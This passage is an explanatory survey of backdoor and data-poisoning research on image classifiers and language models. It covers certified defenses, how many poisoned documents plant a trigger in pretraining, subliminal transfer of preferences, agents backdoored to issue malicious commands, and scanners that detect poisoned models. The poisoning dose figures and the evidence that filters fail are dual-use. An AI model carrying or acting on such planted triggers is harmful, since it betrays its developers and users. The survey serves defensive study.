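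| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy on ordinary images | Additions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 network trains on about 200 images and is only 35% accurate on its own. More parts allow a larger lead in principle, but networks this weak disagree so often that the actual leads shrink. A vote of 170 to 79 would be unusually decisive on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks in the spectral signatures experiments were about 92% accurate on the same dataset. The attacks on them used 250 or 500 poisoned images, far more than this guarantee covers, although the vote might still resist such attacks.

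The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn visual features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. With 400 parts, this version was 95.80% accurate on German signs, and its guarantee covered 176 changed labels by the same measure. It offers no guarantee against the yellow square, because that attack changes the images too.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by feeding each example to several networks in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the networks learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. Better learning from small datasets would then be the main way to strengthen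 the guarantees further.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find backdoors, or trojans, in finished models. Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 extended it to more kinds of AI and to trying to remove the backdoors. Evaluators ran the competing teams' detectors on models the teams could not see in advance, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The programme excluded methods that search training data for poison, because many organisations use models whose training data they cannot inspect.

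The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it on any inputs. It was fast and did best on smaller models when the team had reference models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, the approach used in Neural Cleanse, needed far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

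Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Removing a backdoor was even harder than detecting one. Teams could weaken a backdoor but could not be certain that the model was clean afterwards, and removing one without harming ordinary performance remains an unsolved problem. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

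The programme also found "natural" trojans in models that nobody had attacked. For example, a model that always associates cows with grass has a weakness that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags a natural trojan has found a real fault, even if its user wrongly suspects sabotage. Attacks are therefore harder to prove, but the detectors are also useful for finding ordinary shortcuts.

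Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including careful data sourcing, checks on where models came from, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Their report is a government agency's account of its own programme, so it may overstate the programme's influence. Their admissions about removal and language models are more persuasive for the same reason.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

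Better detectors might overcome some of these failures, but Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that others are unavoidable under certain assumptions. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with a secret key can feasibly produce. A dishonest trainer can build a model that behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this model differs from an honestly trained one.

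Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has the model's weights and training data. It applies to certain methods that learn from random features, which the computer produces by transforming each input using random numbers. The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers.

Both results assume that standard cryptography is secure and that the attacker controls the training. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can find the backdoor, so a detector with unlimited computing time might still succeed. The second result also covers only particular training methods, not every deep network. These proofs should worry a company that outsources the training of its sign classifier, but they don't show that a stranger who contributes a few pictures could hide a backdoor equally well.

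Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the stranger could not, at least if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Ordinary training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples, correctly labeled by whether they trigger the backdoor, could therefore learn the rule through the same training. This means the attacker couldn't install a rule too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

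The argument requires full access to the model, knowledge of the training procedure, and the sorted examples. A customer who doesn't suspect yellow notes has no such examples. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from noticing that a backdoor exists, and his result concerns only reconstruction.

### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues describe a problem in detecting planted triggers that even unlimited computing time would not solve. Two collections of cat pictures could be identical, with some of the cats wearing hats, even though an attacker added the hats to one collection and the photographers of the other happened to like cats in hats. A detector that is given only the pictures and labels has to classify both collections the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

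Some triggers work without poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture showed. They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a network more likely to classify them as deer.

They conclude that a detector can separate triggers from natural features only by assuming something about the data or the attack. The spectral signatures method assumes that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal vectors, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Deep Partition Aggregation doesn't separate the two, but it gives a useful guarantee only if the features needed for good accuracy are common enough to appear in most parts of the training data. Many useful features are rare, which helps explain the method's loss of accuracy.

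Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature by how much the network's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set contains one more of them:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on such examples after training with k of them. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Their detection method uses an approximation that needs less computation to find and remove the examples that support the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method will remove clean examples instead, although an attacker could then exploit that natural feature more effectively than the planted one.

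Only provenance could show whether someone had planted the hats. A car maker, however, can correct a dangerous response to yellow notes without knowing whether it was planted or arose naturally. It can photograph stop signs with notes, stickers and dirt on them, label the photographs correctly, and use some for retraining and the rest for testing. This will not protect against a trigger that nobody has thought of.

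## How many poisoned documents it takes to alter a language model

The attacker who trained the traffic-sign classifier could poison as many pictures as he liked, but a stranger who wants to plant a backdoor in a large language model can only put text where the developer might collect it. Any poisoned text that is collected will be mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text. Whether the attack is practical depends on how many more poisoned documents a larger training set requires.

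Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker control 0.1% of the training tokens in most of their experiments. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

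Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to alter a language model. The earlier study trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share of poison was always the same amount. Comparing its models of different sizes therefore could not have shown whether the share or the amount mattered.

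### Gibberish after a trigger

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size, with datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, training 72 models in all.

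Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable given what came before:

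perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages, once with the trigger and once without. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50. They chose this threshold by judgement, as the point where the text had noticeably deteriorated. Most successful attacks exceeded it by a wide margin.

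The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Anthropic collaborated on the study, and the rises in the table are approximate values from the charts in its account.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
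| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680). Their share of the data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack was no weaker. With 500 documents, the rise was between about 355 and 460 at all four model sizes.

Comparing model sizes doesn't isolate the effect of clean text, because larger models also learn more from each example. More clean text might have weakened the attack while greater size strengthened it by about as much. The runs with half and twice as much text help separate these effects. In the 600-million-parameter models, perplexity rose sharply after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the whole dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the two largest models, it rose after about 100 to 125. The amount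 of clean text therefore seems to have made little difference, and larger models may need slightly fewer poisoned documents. The exact threshold is unknown because no run used a total of between 100 and 250 poisoned documents.

The earlier study's results are roughly consistent with this one when its percentages are converted into tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested lower doses of the gibberish attack and found a clear effect at 0.001% of the data (1 million tokens) and above, but not at the next dose down, 100,000 tokens. In the later study, the attack failed with 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. The comparison is only rough because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after training them further as chatbots.

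### Why clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor

As with the yellow square on stop signs, more clean data supplies no counterexamples, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

Souly and colleagues suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of training steps that include poisoned documents. Each step processes one batch of data and adjusts the model once. If the model has to be adjusted towards the backdoor a certain number of times to learn it, ten poisoned documents in ten batches will do more than ten in one batch. In a run of 100,000 steps, 250 poisoned documents scattered at random would almost all fall in separate batches, so nearly 250 steps would include poison, however much clean text surrounded the documents.

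When the researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poison, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour at higher densities, as the hypothesis predicts. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment four fully poisoned batches were enough. The size of each adjustment probably matters too. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, lowering the learning rate (which scales every adjustment) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given behaviour and way of training.

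The share of poison does matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text worsened a model's predictions on clean text. They did not test backdoors. If ε is the share of corrupted text, the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

In the simplest theory, a is 2 because the loss is flat near the best settings, so a shift in the settings proportional to ε raises the loss in proportion to ε². Diluting the poison 20-fold would then reduce the damage 400-fold. In the runs, a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training progress, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. The damage still shrank as the poisoned share fell. Random corruption probably differs from backdoors in this way because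 clean text counteracts it on the same inputs, whereas clean text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger.

### From English to German

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, a more specific behaviour than producing gibberish. To save computation, they started from saved versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, instead of training from scratch.

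The researchers resumed Pythia's original training from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, regardless of the share. The researchers also inserted poison after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the original 143,000 batches, with the learning rate held constant. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, so a long history of clean training gave no protection. The model's scores on standard tests barely changed.

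Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. Its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 steps, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned documents into the batches. They had too few cases to say which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors. Because 1,700 steps is only about 1% of Pythia's full training, a backdoor learned early in a long run might fade much further.

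The same clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this but still responded to the real trigger, so a tester would be less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

### Poison in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. With n examples in total and m of them poisoned, the results fitted the formula

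success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−r), where r = 0.86^m

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit within the range they tested, so this one is of little use for estimating the number needed in much larger datasets.

The results for GPT-3.5-turbo were similar. The German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

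The order of the data mattered more in fine-tuning than in the pretraining experiments. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The model did not learn the backdoor when the poisoned examples came last and the learning rate had already fallen close to zero. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, as happens when an attacker contributes to a dataset that is then shuffled.

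To imitate safety training, the researchers then trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and in Pythia it fell almost to zero. These results may overstate how well safety training removes planted behaviour, because the examples directly opposed it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can train against it only by luck or if ordinary safety training happens to cover the same behaviour.

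Other fine-tuning studies also find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but they differ on how many are needed. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters learned to answer "Sure" after a trigger from between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, with similar results for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated behaviour in 161 training runs, and none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) claims that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, but this doesn't hold for every measure. In one of its experiments, the average rate of misaligned answers without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) stayed between 3% and 5%, whether none or all of the 970 training examples were poisoned.

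### A harder behaviour in 2026

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours would need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using AI agents that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and then applied clean fine-tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued a malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

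With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because these documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens, whereas 420,000 had produced gibberish. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, at which the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. The agents' behaviour was therefore harder to plant than gibberish, though some of the difference may come from later training, which the gibberish models never had.

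The number of documents also predicted success less well. With the same trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance strongly affects such experiments. At a higher dose, three runs of the largest model that differed only in random seed had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%. The results are too noisy to show that the poisoned share of the training data matters, but they also don't support the claim that a constant number of documents produces this behaviour across model sizes.

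With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, one version of the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three had trained on 100 billion tokens, so the difference was due only to model size and chance. The backdoor persisted through all later training, and the poisoned models were no less accurate on ordinary tasks than an unpoisoned one.

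Some studies have not found that larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that shifted a model's preference between two named entities without a trigger. After pretraining, the shift was roughly as large in big models as in small ones. After fine-tuning, about 40% of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. An attack that made models misclassify text worked well at most sizes but mostly failed on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That same model was among the most susceptible to another attack, which stopped models from refusing requests.

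### From test models to deployed ones

Concern about deployed systems relies on extrapolating a trend from smaller models. The largest model in the Souly study had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. Anthropic acknowledges it is unclear whether the trend holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

These experiments also leave open the effect of longer training. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, which they state is about 5% of the data for a full training run of OLMo, an open model. A full run of the 7-billion-parameter version would therefore use nearly 300 tokens per parameter. The extra clean text may not dilute a backdoor, but a backdoor learned early would have much longer to fade. Many developers also finish pretraining with a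 phase of carefully chosen text, and Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how this phase interacts with poisoning.

An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Gibberish is easy to filter because it has high perplexity. If a filter removes a fraction f of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to place 250 / (1 − f) of them for 250 to remain. A filter that removes 99% raises the number from 250 to 25,000. That would be a serious obstacle for one person with a few websites, but perhaps not for someone who can generate pages automatically.

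Anthropic argues that access to training data was always the main limit on attackers, and that anyone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could make that page longer. But if the number of training steps that include poisoned text matters, a longer page would help only if the developer's software split it into pieces that ended up in different batches.

The clean text makes the poisoned documents harder to find, even though it does not protect the model. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's data would contain about 260 million documents, roughly one in a million of them poisoned. A reviewer choosing documents at random would have to read about 720,000 for an even chance of finding a poisoned one, compared with about 33,000 for the smallest model.

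Whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot seems to depend on the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions, or favour a chosen product or false claim all persisted. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not persist, perhaps because safety training includes many examples of refusing them. Zhang and colleagues suspected instead that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. If so, a more capable model might retain it.

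They propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in a full-scale pretraining run, then check which ones remain after their own safety training. This would test whether the trend holds for models of that size.

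## Poisoned training text that looks clean, and tests of the finished model

Anyone who read the poisoned documents in the last section would notice the gibberish. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. A model instructed to love a certain animal wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal.

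### Subliminal learning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two copies of the same model act as teacher and student. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

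Before training, the student model's answers contained "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After training, the figure rose to as much as 50.4%, or 97.9% when the system prompt called the student "ChatGPT" in both training and testing. Students trained under other prompts reached only about 20% in the same test. A student trained as "ChatGPT" but tested as "Qwen" used "wolf" in at most 1% of its answers. The researchers found similar effects for cats, eagles and owls but not for dolphins, and none in Meta's Llama 3.1.

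The prompt about wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the student adjusts its weights to write similar ones. Because the two models started with the same weights, this adjustment may also reproduce the preference behind the teacher's numbers. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this account. One group suggested that making one token more likely unavoidably does the same for certain unrelated tokens. Another found that the effect disappeared if training skipped the digits on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

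The way the student trains also matters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, the original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed and training learns only a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are thin matrices whose width is the rank r, and α scales the correction. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 64,000 adjustable numbers. The preference for wolves was absent at rank 2, strongest at rank 32 and almost gone at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. They infer that a correction of intermediate rank can match the teacher's numbers only in ways that also shift the preference.

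They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of this kind of training, but that may not be true of commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

The effect seems to need a shared starting model, which would further hinder an attacker. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect fell almost to zero when Qwen trained on data from GPT-4o.

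### Data that survive inspection and rewriting

Draganov and colleagues then adapted the idea to ordinary instructions and answers, and found that the model writing the data and the model trained on it no longer had to share a starting model. Their datasets look like harmless collections of short answers, but a model trained on one comes to favour a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Data written by Google's Gemma-3 affected GPT-4.1 and models from several other families. They measured success as the share of 50 "name your favourite" questions that the model answered with the target. For Reagan, the rate was 96% in one Qwen model, 74% in a Llama model and 6% in Gemma-4. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

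The researchers tried eleven treatments of the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of it. Some looked for unusual word frequencies or asked a language model to judge the examples, both with and without a full description of the attack. Another had a language model rewrite every answer. Four more, including the spectral signatures method from the traffic-sign section, looked for examples whose internal representations differed from the rest. The last was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which no ordinary defender would have.

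In the main tests, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean examples about as often. The table gives success rates for GPT-4.1 mini after five of the treatments.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth removed | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
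| Every answer rewritten | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the effect of even the strongest defences marginal, which seems too pessimistic for rewriting. It removed more than two thirds of the Reagan effect in this model, although it did nothing against the pro-UK data. Word counts and the uninformed judge each caught every poisoned example in an older attack that relied on a strange trigger word, so the defences were not simply bad.

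The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the developer would have had to take a whole collection from the attacker. Mixing in clean examples weakened the attack. Unlike the backdoors in the last section, this attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything, or whether the method could plant more harmful behaviour than a preference.

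Nobody has identified what in the text carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations between subtle wording and particular subjects. They were puzzled that text made by a different method, which openly praised the target, usually had less effect than the text that looked clean.

### Why checking each document is not enough

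A filter has to decide about each document separately, but training adds up small influences from all of them. Suppose a certain digit is a 4 in 20% of ordinary documents and 23% of poisoned ones. Finding a 4 in one document raises the odds that it is poisoned by a factor of only 1.15, too little to justify deleting it. But 10,000 poisoned documents would contain about 2,300 fours instead of 2,000, a difference much larger than the 40 or so that chance would typically produce.

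The classifier in the last row of the table was in a similar position. It sorted examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If it was equally accurate for every class, it would correctly label about 600 of 2,000 examples from a poisoned dataset, rather than the 400 expected from guessing. So a classifier too weak to pick out the poisoned examples could still give good grounds for rejecting the whole dataset.

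But the developer would need to know what to compare the dataset with, and a real attacker does not reveal the target. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on whole datasets with data provenance and tests of the finished model.

Their own tests of finished models had mixed results. Petri, a system in which one language model questions another and a third judges the conversation, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Asking the model directly about its favourite things worked better. A judge found something wrong in every evaluation of the models with an unconditional preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

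### Poison that affects one task

Some poisoned models misbehave whenever they do a particular task, without needing a trigger. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a test set of such attacks in *PoisonForge*. An attack might, for example, make a model mention Guatemala whenever it writes a poem. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones.

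Eleven of the 12 models put the planted content into more than 70% of their responses to the target task in the configuration that worked best for each model. The average over all configurations was 38.8%. The content appeared in an average of 0.47% of responses to other tasks. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by one percentage point on average and never by more than 3.4, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the attack. The attack's success rate fell from 34% for outputs of 100 words to 12% for outputs of 1,000 words.

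Three of the same researchers also developed a scanner for this kind of poison. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) assumes that the auditor can query both the fine-tuned model and its base model. The auditor needs only the probabilities of each model's five most likely next tokens, not the weights or the training data.

The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. Both models read the same 4,229 prompts, covering 141 tasks, together with continuations that the base model wrote. At each position, the scanner compares the probabilities p and q that the two models give to the next token:

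D = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they have no predictions in common. If the base model gives one word a probability of 100%, and the fine-tuned model gives that word 20% and "Guatemala" 80%, D is about 0.61. The scanner averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

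Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data also changes a model's predictions, so the second stage samples responses to the three tasks from both models and searches for strings of up to six words that the base model never produced. The scanner flags the fine-tuned model if one of these strings appears in at least 60% of its responses to a task. In one poisoned model, "guatemala" appeared in 87% of the poems.

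The researchers tested 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. The scanner identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. It caught 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its summaries of dialogues.

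The shortlist of three tasks is important for avoiding false alarms. When the second stage ran on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because a model that has learned any new habit of phrasing is likely to show it on at least one task. But a short list can leave out the poisoned task. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the scanner identified the right task for eight when the ordinary training data covered 20 tasks, and for at most two when the data covered 40 or 100. Expanding the list to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but the second stage then required more than three times as much computation.

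The scanner cannot find a task that isn't on its list of 141. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the scanner passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It can also miss planted words that the base model already uses, or content that varies in wording. The researchers designed the main attacks themselves, which makes the evidence weaker than if another group had done so. They also tried two attacks published by others, but only with the first stage of the scanner.

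### Searching for a trigger

A scanner built for one kind of poison may fail to detect another. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tested an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger. It flagged two of four models with triggers and none of 18 with task-level poison.

*ToxScreen* focuses on triggers and uses about 800 backdoored models. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The simplest method worked best. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a suitable input never found the trigger.

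The researchers had put the planted trigger among the 24,000 candidates, so the test measures how well the method recognises a trigger when it tries one. Finding a trigger is harder, because a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens allows 576 million combinations even for two-token triggers. Triggers based on a concept may be easier to find by accident. A Llama model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

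Many ordinary tokens also set off the behaviour. In one Llama model, the median token that was not the trigger made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer to "safe". To separate planted triggers from such accidents, the researchers measured σ₁, the strength of the connection between the input and the weights behind the model's normal behaviour. They then calculated how far each candidate c reduced it:

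ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

Planted triggers usually reduced σ₁ to less than 80% of its normal value, while most accidental ones did not. This difference helps narrow a list of suspected triggers, but *ToxScreen* does not report the overall rate at which the method would flag clean models.

Some backdoored models also scored differently from clean models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Their scores differed by up to 10% from those of models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Scores on other standard tests barely changed, much as in *PoisonForge*. A developer could use the TruthfulQA difference to detect a backdoor only with a good estimate of a clean model's score.

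### Scanning models that write code

An attacker may poison a coding assistant's training data to make it suggest insecure programs. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, a scanner for detecting this kind of poisoning. It needs no access to the model beyond its outputs, but the auditor must specify in advance which security flaws to look for and supply 20 harmless, unfinished programs for each.

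The scanner adds one token to the end of all 20 programs, lets the model continue them, and repeats this for each token in a vocabulary. If the token is the first one of the planted code, a poisoned model tends to write the rest. The scanner then replaces variable names and values with placeholders so that programs with the same structure match. When one structure dominates the continuations, a separate language model (GPT-5 mini) checks it for the chosen flaw. Both steps are necessary because programmers often write the same harmless code. For example, adding the word "month" can lead a clean model to list the months every time.

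The main test of CodeScan covered three security flaws, using 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones, all with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan detected every poisoned model. Its average false-alarm rate was 7.41%, or two of the 27 clean models. It also worked on six larger models and on two other flaws.

These results apply only to flaws on the auditor's list. When the researchers planted three versions of the same flaw in one model, the scanner missed one of the three snippets, although that attack and one of the others rarely worked. As with natural trojans, an alarm would not prove that someone attacked the model, because the model could have learned the same insecure habit from careless programmers' code.

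### One poisoned model in a thousand

Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner flags 95% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. A website that scans 100,000 models can expect these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Of the 5,090 flagged models, only 95, or 1.9%, are poisoned. In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

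P(poisoned | flagged) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, the scanners' measured rates imply that about 1.3% of CodeScan's flags would be correct, and about 1.5% of *Localize-and-Detect*'s flags on Llama models. Clean models would be so much more common that nearly all flags would be wrong, even if a scanner caught every poisoned model.

If about one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a scanner that detects 95% of poisoned models can flag no more than about one clean model in 1,050 for at least half of its flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is that low, researchers would have to test more than 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The studies above tested a few dozen each. One false alarm among 30 clean models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

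A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 poisoned and 250 clean models flagged, so 27% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if both scanners look for repeated phrases, "make sure" would probably mislead both. Choosing which models to scan would help more. If one in ten models from a source is poisoned, 68% of the flags on that source's models would be correct.

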